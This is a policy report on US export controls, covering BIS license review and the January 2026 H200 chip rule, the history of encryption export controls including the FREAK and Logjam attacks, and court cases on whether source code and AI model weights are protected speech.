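The complaints had changed somewhat by June 2025, when GAO published an audit of the process. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had already agreed to. Nobody had told Defense, whose staff found out when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new ones.

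BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven. In three cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in two they concerned items or uses outside the application. BIS relied on a 2014 memorandum about standard license terms, but Defense answered that the memorandum didn't allow BIS to act alone. BIS may well have been right that the conditions were unnecessary, but Defense could not have objected because it didn't know about the changes. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other departments before making such changes.

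The departments also lacked easy access to the same information. BIS writes reports on whether foreign buyers are trustworthy, but it kept them on a classified site that few people at Defense and Energy could open. Energy officials sometimes didn't know a report existed. Some reviewers recommended denial just to start the dispute procedure, because BIS then had to share what it knew. This slowed reviews and took up senior officials' time on cases that might have involved no real disagreement.

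The department's inspector general was more favorable to BIS, finding its approval process adequate for reducing the risk of improper approvals for China (Commerce Department OIG, 2024). Auditors examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for China that BIS had approved over five years and found none that violated the EAR, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China*. That shows licensing officers followed the rules, but it doesn't settle Defense's complaint about how Commerce uses the discretion they leave it.

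### Volume, delays and staff

BIS processed 24,782 applications in fiscal year 2013, about 38,000 a year from 2018 to 2023, and about 30,500 in calendar year 2025. The last full breakdown of outcomes is for fiscal year 2023, when BIS approved 85%, returned 13% without a decision and denied 2%. Outright denials are rare, but some companies probably don't apply when they expect one.

The average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal year 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase had happened by the end of 2024, before the bureau's current leadership arrived, though a July 2026 letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blamed that leadership for all of it. BIS points out that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025.

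However, the average can fail to reflect a backlog because it includes only the applications that BIS has finished. An application that has been waiting for a year doesn't count toward the average until BIS decides it.

Surveys of exporters show much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* collected answers from 31 firms between January and March 2026:

- 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit.
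- 54% had lost business because of delays.
- Firms that sold mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others.

The survey results can't represent all exporters because trade associations distributed the survey, two-thirds of the firms were in the chip industry, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to answer. But the chip industry's data for early 2025 also showed that licensing had slowed for sales to close allies. Licenses for chip exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

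Several firms told CSIS that applications for China had gone through review and were waiting for BIS's leaders to settle the policy. In WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), one current and two former BIS employees similarly said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, was personally screening every application for fear of a wrong decision. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and co-wrote the CSIS study, blamed staff turnover and uncertainty about whether the administration wanted to restrict sales to China or encourage them.

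Exporters used to complain that Defense held up licenses. But the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that in August 2026, only 30% of surveyed companies thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for other agencies, including Defense's technology-security office.

Staffing is a longer-running problem. BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO found that the staff who handle licensing and write regulations grew only from 217 to 218 positions. Applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. BIS had not made a bureau-wide long-term staffing plan since 2016. Its budget request for 2027 would add 370 enforcement positions and some engineers for licensing, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). More licensing officers would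 help with routine cases, but not with applications awaiting a political decision.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

On December 8, 2025, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026). On January 15, 2026, BIS moved chips below set limits on computing power and memory bandwidth from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided they were exported directly from the United States for users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments from other countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

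To get the more favorable review, the exporter has to make a series of certifications, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. Among them are the following:

- The sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, and no such user will get remote access to them.
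- The buyer screens its customers and has described how it protects the chips physically.
- The exporter has listed any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The testing requirement also brings the chips, which are made for Nvidia in Taiwan, into the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the BIS rule contains no fee. But in the same week, Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country.

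The volume cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received since it went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. BIS explains the cap in terms of the number of chips, but the binding text uses their total processing performance, which gives a different limit only if the Chinese and American versions perform differently. Because the cap is based on all past American sales, it allows more exports of chips that have already sold well in the US. It keeps China's supply of a given model below America's, but it isn't based on any estimate of what China could do with that many chips.

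One certification also covers model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, which another company can use to run it. If the Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips without BIS's permission or to anyone the license doesn't name. They also may not give prohibited users remote access to a model trained on the chips. Read literally, the restriction on transfers would require a Chinese laboratory that rents H200s to get BIS's permission before publishing its model for anyone to download.

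BIS was using a hardware license to control software that foreigners would later create with that hardware. The clause doesn't apply to a company that trains models on its own H200s and doesn't rent the chips out. Where it applies, Nvidia has to vouch for what its customers' customers will do with files they can copy in minutes. The Bucy task force doubted in 1976 that sellers would police their own buyers, and computer files are harder to track than machines.

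Kessler argued in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. A group of Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's military and its cyberattacks, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight, with conditions*. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that BIS had licensed a wider group of Chinese buyers by July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible. The US and Chinese governments were still scrutinizing the sales.

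These applications seem to have had priority over others. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve them faster. If so, the long waits for other applications partly reflected the priorities of BIS's leaders.

Later measures dealt with Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced chips still need a license when they go to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips end up (Holland & Knight, 2026). On November 16 it issued an interim final rule that separately requires a license for chips in data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to such companies, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

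### Licenses for foreign staff

A software company may need an export license even if it has no foreign customers. Giving an engineer hired from abroad access to controlled source code is a deemed export. The company has to classify the code and then determine whether sending it to the engineer's country would require a license. If it would, and no exception applies, the company files an application, which goes through the same departments under the same deadlines as other license applications. The company doesn't need a license for engineers with US green cards.

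Employers often face this question when they sponsor a foreign worker, because the forms for several common work visas require them to certify whether the job needs an export license. If it does, they must keep the worker away from the controlled files until the license arrives. On a shared code repository, that means separating the controlled parts and restricting who can open them. Firms in the CSIS survey reported particularly long delays for these licenses, so a new employee may spend months unable to do the work the company hired them for.

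Since October 7, 2022, BIS's new controls on advanced chips have not required companies to get a license to share certain chip designs, chipmaking technology and source code with Chinese nationals working in the United States. A Chinese engineer in California can work on some technology that the company couldn't send to China without a license. This lets companies keep skilled staff, but the engineer can still take the knowledge home, and the inspector general's audit found that BIS could do more to reduce the risk of unauthorized releases. Foreign staff's access to controlled technology also became a problem at Anthropic in June 2026, when the government restricted access to two of the company's models.

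## Controlling encryption software from the 1990s to today

The Commerce Department's longest experience of controlling software is with encryption. Encryption programs scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and spies were once their main users, but by the 1990s banks, online shops and ordinary internet users needed them too. The US government kept strong encryption from most foreign buyers for much of that decade, then removed most restrictions between 1996 and 2000.

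An encryption key is a secret number, and each bit added to its length doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. In the early 1990s the State Department generally let companies export commercial products with keys of up to 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. That limit meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could still read foreign users' messages. Other people could soon read them too, and in August 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations.

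### Encryption as a munition

The State Department controlled encryption under the same law as guns and warplanes, and the NSA advised it on which products were too sensitive to license. State did not have to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, and exporters could not ask a court to review its decision to put an item on the Munitions List. In the early 1990s, State transferred control of nine kinds of encryption product to Commerce, including smart cards and products for financial transactions, but kept control of nearly everything else.

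The main standard above 40 bits was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had adopted in the 1970s for unclassified data. IBM's earlier design had a 128-bit key, which the company reportedly cut to 56 bits after discussions with the NSA. State allowed some exports of DES software to financial institutions and to American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Permission for anything stronger was hard to get. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigned against the controls, collected documents from the period in its *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive*. In one letter from March 1996, State refused to let an American company's foreign branch have software with triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, even though the company owned the branch and had staffed it with Americans. Until February 1996, according to EFF, Americans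 who took encryption software abroad on a laptop were supposed to register as arms dealers.

No law limited the encryption people could use inside the United States. But software companies said it was impractical to make separate domestic and foreign versions, so the export limits also affected what they sold to Americans.

### Key recovery and the National Research Council

The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption that the government could still decrypt when it needed to. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. Civil-liberties groups, companies and technical experts all objected, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history sympathetic to the chip's opponents. In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system, and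 the proposal collapsed.

Officials then turned to key recovery, in which a company or other third party would hold the spare keys instead. Police with a court order could get a suspect's key from that third party and decrypt messages without the suspect knowing. Officials pointed out that businesses also need a spare key when an employee loses one or leaves. Opponents answered that the safety of stored keys depends on the people guarding them, and that a repressive foreign government might demand the keys of human-rights activists.

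Congress had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to study the problem. The council's 16-member committee, which included a former deputy director of the NSA, reported in May 1996. Thirteen of the members received classified briefings. The committee concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harm, partly because encryption prevents crimes such as industrial espionage. It also thought the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing the classified evidence.

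The committee found that export controls had contained encryption hardware reasonably well, but that software crossed borders much more easily. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It said companies should be able to export DES easily, and to export stronger products to approved foreign firms that agreed to provide decrypted information when lawfully requested. The committee considered key recovery unproven and advised the government to test it in its own offices before pressing everyone else to use it.

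### The rule of December 30, 1996

The administration accepted part of this advice. On November 15, 1996, Clinton ordered that control of commercial encryption exports move from State to Commerce, and Commerce's rule took effect on December 30. State kept control of exports of encryption products designed for military use.

Encryption now had its own reason for control, "EI" for encryption items. Exporters needed a license for every destination except Canada. Other departments kept the right to review applications, and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, gained a formal role. The Federal Register (1996) notice also removed several exemptions that other software had. Foreign products containing any amount of controlled American encryption stayed under the EAR, without the usual 25% allowance. The exclusion for published software no longer covered encryption, although a printed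 book of source code remained exempt. Americans also needed permission to help foreigners develop encryption of the kind the rule controlled.

Clinton had also ruled out foreign availability assessments. He determined that exports could harm national security even if foreign firms sold comparable products, and that officials could not discuss the evidence in public or in court without exposing secrets. Companies therefore could not use the main legal argument Congress had given exporters against a control.

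The rule offered exporters three ways to avoid individual licenses. After a one-time review, which could take as little as seven days, Commerce could release mass-market software with 40-bit keys from the special controls. It would also approve key-recovery products of any strength if the exporter named an acceptable organization to hold the keys. The third option was a temporary deal for 56-bit products without key recovery.

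A company that wanted to export email software with 56-bit keys had to submit it for review, along with a business plan showing how the company would develop or market key-recovery products over the next two years. If Commerce approved, the company could export for six months. It then had to report its progress, and could renew the permission only if it was meeting the plan's milestones. Commerce estimated that writing a plan would take 40 hours and each progress report eight. All these permissions would end on December 31, 1998, but companies could still support existing customers after that and, with a license, sell them more copies.

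The Research Council had recommended making DES easy to export without requiring companies to promise key recovery. The administration instead used export permission to get companies to build key recovery, which no domestic law required. Since many companies sold the same product at home and abroad, the policy could have put key recovery into software sold in the United States as well.

### Loosening the controls, 1997 to 2000

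The administration kept revising these terms, as the Congressional Research Service describes. None of the changes applied to Cuba, Iran or the other countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

| Announced | What companies could export without an individual license | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | 56-bit products | A commitment to key recovery |
| May 1997 | Products of any strength designed for financial transactions | One-time review |
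| September 1998 | 56-bit products to any buyer; stronger ones to American firms' subsidiaries and, in many countries, to insurers, health providers and online merchants | One-time review |
| September 1999 | Products of any strength to non-government buyers; retail products to any buyer | One-time review and, for some products, sales reports |
| July 2000 | Most products to any buyer in 23 countries, including the European Union's members | Usually no waiting period after asking for a review |

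The 1998 change ended the requirement that exporters of 56-bit products promise key recovery. By then those products were no longer very secure. In July 1998 EFF had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours.

*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a Bureau of Export Administration rule published on January 14, carried out the 1999 announcement. It let companies sell "retail" encryption to anyone, including foreign governments. Officials classified a product as retail based on what it did, how many copies the company sold and through which channels, how easily a buyer could modify it, and whether it needed substantial support, which did not include ordinary help-desk calls. Companies still needed a license to sell non-retail products to a government. They could sell them to anyone else 30 days after submitting a complete request for review, unless officials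 told them otherwise.

The rule made an even larger difference to people who gave software away. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) explained how the old rules had treated open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and reuse. Most open-source developers could post their work online without an export license, but those who wrote encryption could not. The restriction even covered programs that contained no encryption but had an interface for others to add it.

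From January 2000, a developer could post encryption source code without a review after emailing Commerce the web address or a copy. Foreigners who built products with the code didn't need a review either. The Bureau of Export Administration accepted that people in embargoed countries might download the code, and it did not treat posting it as a knowing export to them.

### Why the government gave way

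The failure of key recovery best explains the timing of the 1998 change. Companies liked the idea of a spare key for lost data, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that they wanted the market to drive development and didn't want the government to decide who could hold the keys. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that American officials could open. The administration dropped the commitment about three months before the two-year bargain was due to expire. But the failure of key recovery doesn't explain why the administration made exports easier, since it could have let the bargain lapse, which would have returned most 56-bit products to individual licensing.

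Pressure from industry and Congress helps explain why the controls loosened. In 1997 a House bill to remove most of them had more than 245 co-sponsors, a majority of the chamber. According to *The Encryption Debate* (Best 1998), two committees then rewrote it after briefings from the NSA and other agencies. The Intelligence Committee's version would have banned the sale within the United States of any encryption that authorized officials could not decrypt immediately. The bill never reached a House floor vote. A similar one was moving through committees in 1999, when the administration announced its largest concession. Congress never passed either bill, but officials had reason to fear that it might pass one.

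Industry's main complaint was lost sales. Kehl and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s, experts were projecting losses in the billions of dollars. Companies could not easily show how many customers they had already lost because their exported products used short encryption keys. Still, the administration took the argument seriously. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the White House decided that secure communications and a strong technology industry were worth some loss of intelligence.

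Foreign products alone are a weaker explanation, because they were already on sale in 1996, when Clinton declared them irrelevant. An article published by FEE, a free-market advocacy group, claimed that more than 900 software makers in nearly 70 countries sold strong encryption, but that count doesn't show how good the products were or who bought them. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, conceded in 1997 that foreign encryption was widely available, including online, but argued that few companies would trust downloaded programs and that serious customers would want the support American firms could provide.

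The United States also tried to reduce the foreign competition. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption above 64 bits, which their lists had exempted. But companies soon worried that the European Union would let its own firms export freely to favored countries. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised to respond if that happened, and six months later the administration announced easier exports to the EU's members and eight other countries. Foreign competition seems to have been decisive for that step, at least.

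Lawsuits probably had their greatest effect on the rules for source code. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, holding that the encryption rules unconstitutionally restricted speech. The administration announced its new policy four months later. But it had already loosened the controls several times, courts had ruled differently in similar cases, and the new policy also covered hardware and finished programs. In 1996 EFF had accused the administration of wanting to transfer control of encryption exports to Commerce to escape three constitutional lawsuits. If that was the aim, the transfer failed to achieve it, because the appeals court struck down Commerce's own rules.

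Free distribution over the internet affected the text of the rule more directly. The administration postponed its draft in late 1999 after companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticized it. The final version restricted source code less, partly to take account of open-source development, the Bureau of Export Administration wrote. Software that anyone can download has no named customer for a licensing officer to examine.

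### What the controls achieved and what they cost

The security agencies wanted export controls to prevent strong encryption from becoming the standard that everyone used. They never claimed that controls could keep it from every determined foreigner. Crowell testified that immediate decontrol would make the NSA's work much harder and cause it to lose intelligence, including on military targets. NSA officials expected American software to become the standard for international business. If that software lacked key recovery, they would lose access to a great deal of traffic at once. A weak default helps an eavesdropper even when better products exist, because people use what is convenient, as they do when they discuss sensitive matters on ordinary telephones.

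FBI director Louis Freeh similarly warned that unbreakable encryption would "ultimately devastate" the ability to fight crime and terrorism. Best cites an estimate that investigators had encountered encryption in 500 to 1,000 criminal cases over the previous few years, and that the number was growing by 50–100% a year. Courts were then approving about 1,200 criminal wiretaps a year.

The controls plausibly delayed the spread of strong encryption. Even Kehl and colleagues, who oppose the controls, describe delay as the government's purpose and say that many companies exported weaker versions or stayed out of foreign markets. The amount of intelligence the delay saved is unknown because the evidence is classified. The Cipher Brief's account suggests that decontrol did minimal damage to collection. Very few people used encryption at first because it was expensive, slow and difficult to set up,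 and the growth of the internet gave intelligence agencies far more to read. If that is right, cost and inconvenience protected the NSA's access after 2000, and they probably provided much of the protection before then too.

Some of the harm appeared much later. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two use a longer kind of key to agree on the secret key for the session. This key needs many more bits to be safe because an attacker can break it with mathematics, without trying every value. American rules limited it to 512 bits in exported products, so the designers of the web's security protocols added "export-grade" modes that used these short keys. Browsers stopped requesting these modes after the rules changed, but many servers still accepted them.

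In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this leftover. It worked as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for a connection of normal strength.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The website sends back a 512-bit key.
4. The browser should reject the key but, because of a programming error, accepts it.
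5. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter everything the two exchange.

The attack was cheap because servers usually created one export-grade key and kept using it until someone restarted them. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers spent about $100 to break the key for the NSA's public website. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) found that 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted export-grade encryption on the day of the announcement, though this later fell to 6.5%. The vulnerable browsers included Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome.

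The Logjam attack, described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), followed two months later. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even browsers without the FREAK error were exposed. The attack worked on 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains. Most of these sites used one of two large prime numbers. After a week of calculation on each prime, the researchers could break a single connection in about 70 seconds.

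Adrian and colleagues write that the government had intended keys of this size to be breakable only by the NSA. Two decades of advances in computers and mathematics let university researchers break them too. Software makers and website operators share the blame, since they'd had 15 years to remove the old modes. But the modes existed only because of the export rules, and the people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whose encryption the rules had never limited.

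### What an encryption exporter must do today

The special controls on encryption still exist, although companies can now export most products under them without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mainly reduced the paperwork. In 2010 it let companies export less sensitive products immediately after registering, instead of waiting 30 days for a technical review (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2010). In 2016 it dropped the registration and moved much of the information into an annual report, according to *BIS Publishes New Encryption Rule* by the law firm Wiley.

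An exporter's duties now depend on the kind of encryption product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the license exception that covers most of these products.

| Product | Before export | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Finished mass-market product with standard encryption, such as a messaging app | The company classifies it | Usually no report |
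| Ordinary business product with standard encryption | The company classifies it | Annual report by February 1 |
| Encryption chip or software library that is not mass-market | The company asks BIS to classify it, and may have to wait 30 days | Usually no report |
| More sensitive product, such as high-capacity network equipment or a tool for attacking networks | The company asks BIS to classify it, and may have to wait 30 days; some buyers require a license | Sales reports every six months, with some exceptions |

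A company with an ordinary business product mainly has to submit a spreadsheet listing each product it has classified itself. If it has nothing to add the next year, it must confirm that by email. Braverman and Wong (2024) reminded exporters that the report is due in February, and the reporting instructions were still in force in August 2026. People who publish source code with standard encryption no longer have to notify BIS, but those who publish non-standard encryption still do.

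The rules are stricter for equipment that protects large networks, including equipment that handles at least 250 megabits per second of encrypted long-distance traffic with keys longer than 80 bits. Many home internet connections are now faster than that. Companies can sell such equipment to private buyers in most countries under the exception, but may need a license to sell it to a government outside a list of close partners. The exception covers no exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. It also does not cover code-breaking or network-attack tools if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them on a system without its owner's permission.

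The NSA still sees what encryption products companies export. Companies must send their encryption reports to both BIS and an "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The coordinator also reviews every request to classify an encryption product.

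## When publishing code counts as protected speech

Congress has barred most lawsuits against export controls, but it cannot bar challenges based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s, three Americans brought such challenges against the encryption rules. Only one of their cases produced a ruling that still binds any court, and that ruling covers only source code, although the cases are often said to have established that code is speech.

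Source code is hard to classify under the First Amendment because people read it and computers also run it, once another program has translated it into object code. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) quoted an example from the computer scientist Harold Abelson, a method for finding square roots. The method starts with a guess, averages it with the original number divided by the guess, and repeats with the result. For the square root of 9, a first guess of 1 leads to 5, then 3.4, then about 3.02. Written as a few lines of code, the method is expressive because a programmer who reads it learns how to find a square root, and functional because a computer that runs it finds the root whether or not anyone understands the code.

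### Karn and the floppy disk

In February 1994, the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether it controlled exports of *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption programs. State said it did not. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. State classified the disk as a munition, and Karn sued in 1995.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decision to treat the disk as a munition. He considered the First Amendment claim but rejected it under intermediate scrutiny, the test courts apply to rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Such a rule passes if it serves an important government interest and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. The standard example is the case of David O'Brien,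 who burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever O'Brien meant by burning his. Rules that target a message face strict scrutiny, which few survive.

Richey found that the government wanted to keep encryption away from foreign intelligence targets and did not object to any idea on the disk. Karn replied that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to weigh this argument because he saw it as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy. He also thought the government could reasonably treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk.

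Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the disk. In a footnote he declined to rule on source code without a programmer's comments, calling it "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function."

After Clinton moved encryption export controls to Commerce, the appeals court sent Karn's case back. According to the Congressional Research Service, the trial court then ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the printed code differed for someone building a working encryption system. But the rules of January 2000 let Karn export the code, and he agreed to have the case dismissed. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) wrote that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes." His case set no binding precedent, because other judges don't have to follow a federal trial judge's ruling.

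### Bernstein and the withdrawn opinion

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the government controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. He thought the distinction was absurd, because a programmer could build encryption out of a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to show how. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so the program could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

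The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license to publish the code and a set of instructions in English, and even his academic paper. It dropped its claim to the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code was speech, and in December she ruled that State's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. She reached the same conclusion about Commerce's new rules in August 1997 (*Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, 1997). She was not persuaded by the statement in Clinton's order that the government was controlling encryption software for its "functional capacity," not for any information it conveyed.

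A prior restraint stops people before they speak, as when an official must approve each issue of a newspaper before it goes to press. A libel suit, by contrast, comes after the article appears. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

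A licensing system for speech can be constitutional if it has the strong safeguards that the Supreme Court described in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly and must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly.

In May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed with Patel. Fletcher, who wrote the opinion, found that export officials had almost unlimited discretion because they could refuse a license whenever they thought publication might conflict with national security or foreign policy. The president also had no deadline for deciding a case, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. The government argued that source code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that speech does not lose its protection just because it can also control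 a machine.

She also limited her ruling, writing that much software "surely is not" expressive, giving no opinion on object code, and not deciding whether intermediate or strict scrutiny applied. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, regarded source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. He wrote that most people who receive it want to use it rather than discuss it. He thought Bernstein might still win by showing that the rules violated his own rights, but not by attacking them as a whole.

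On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion, less than five months after it was issued, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing. In February 2000 Commerce reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code, but he continued to challenge the remaining requirements.

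At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce several of the encryption rules. For example, researchers working together at a conference would not have to email the government every time they changed an algorithm. Judge Patel dismissed Bernstein's case in July 2003. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003) reports that she wrote that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement."

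A withdrawn opinion is not a precedent, so the most famous of the three cases created no binding law either. Other judges can still use Fletcher's reasoning if they find it convincing. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law professor's comment, accused the government of avoiding a final ruling by easing the rules whenever it was about to lose and promising not to prosecute people the rules still covered.

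### Junger and what remains binding

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 Commerce told him that four of his five programs were on the control list. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but might need a license for an electronic copy. Junger sued without applying for one. The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption source code is "inherently functional."

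The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision on April 4, 2000. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The code's function matters later, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it.

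Martin pointed to intermediate scrutiny for that stage, but a more demanding version than Richey had applied. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural," and that its rule will actually reduce them. Foreign availability therefore becomes relevant again. If foreigners can easily download the same program elsewhere, the government will struggle to show that stopping an American from posting it does much good.

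The court did not apply this test to the encryption rules. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the January 2000 version and decide whether Junger could challenge the rules as a whole without seeking a license. Junger then settled. In a statement republished in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, he said he still had constitutional doubts about the new rules but didn't want to risk losing what he had won on appeal.

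The appeals court's ruling in Junger v. Daley binds federal trial judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. They must accept that the First Amendment protects source code, but they may still uphold an export control on it. The ruling did not cover object code, and the court never decided whether the encryption rules were constitutional.

Later writers often claim more than this. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls Patel's 1997 ruling the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment, though no other court has to follow it. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay about AI models, says that courts have consistently protected code and that any prior restraint on publishing it must pass strict scrutiny. But Richey never decided whether code was speech, Fletcher did not decide which level of scrutiny applied, and Martin discussed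 intermediate scrutiny.

### What the EAR treat as published

Most publishers of software never need a constitutional argument, because the EAR do not apply to most software and information that is public or being made public. The main test is whether anyone can get the material and pass it on without restriction. Selling a book, placing a report in a public library, speaking at an open conference and posting a file on a public website all count as publishing. Sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers also counts if the author intends to publish it.

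Suppose an engineer in Texas writes a program for designing advanced chips. If she has the right to post it on a public website, she doesn't need a license to do so, and people in China can download it. But if she emails it to three Chinese companies that promise to keep it secret, she has exported it and may need a license.

The exclusion is narrower for encryption. Software in the main encryption entry falls outside the EAR only if its source code is public, so a company can't remove a compiled program in that entry from the EAR by posting it for download while keeping the source code secret. In 2020 BIS made another exception, for files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Posting those files online may still require a license.

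BIS wrote the exclusion and can change it, as it did for encryption and guns. It is unclear how far the First Amendment would let BIS go if it did the same for model weights.

### Releasing model weights to the public

A developer who posts model weights for anyone to download is publishing them in the ordinary sense. BIS exempted published weights from its January 2025 rule, citing their economic and social benefits, but did not concede a constitutional right to publish them. BIS could therefore weigh those benefits differently for a more dangerous model.

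The best argument for protection starts with research. A paper can describe an experiment, but other scientists need the weights to check the result, look for hidden biases or study how the model works. Fletcher made a similar point about peer review, noting that cryptographers could compile source code and test whether a method was secure. Developers also make many choices about what a model will say and how, and the weights record the result. People can't read those choices in the numbers, but they can't read a digital music file that way either, and the First Amendment still protects the song.

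EFF argues more broadly that activists, innovators and ordinary users need language models to exercise their freedom of expression. That argument concerns what people can do with a model once they have it, but Fletcher's ruling rested on Bernstein's right to speak, not on foreigners' right to hear him. A developer would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that it was communicating something by releasing the weights.

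The argument against protection is that weights communicate almost nothing to a reader. Bernstein won with extensive evidence that cryptographers write and read source code to explain ideas to one another. Nobody writes the billions of numbers in a large model by hand, and an expert reading them would learn very little. People download weights mainly to run the model, so weights resemble object code more than source code. The comparison with music is also imperfect, because a music file reproduces a performance, whereas a model produces new text that its developer never wrote or saw. A developer who could not release weights could still publish the training method, the test results and the reasoning behind the design.

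A Lawfare article argues against a general right to distribute weights. The functional argument seems stronger for most commercial releases than for a university group that releases a small model as part of a study. A court might protect the university group's release without treating every file of weights as speech.

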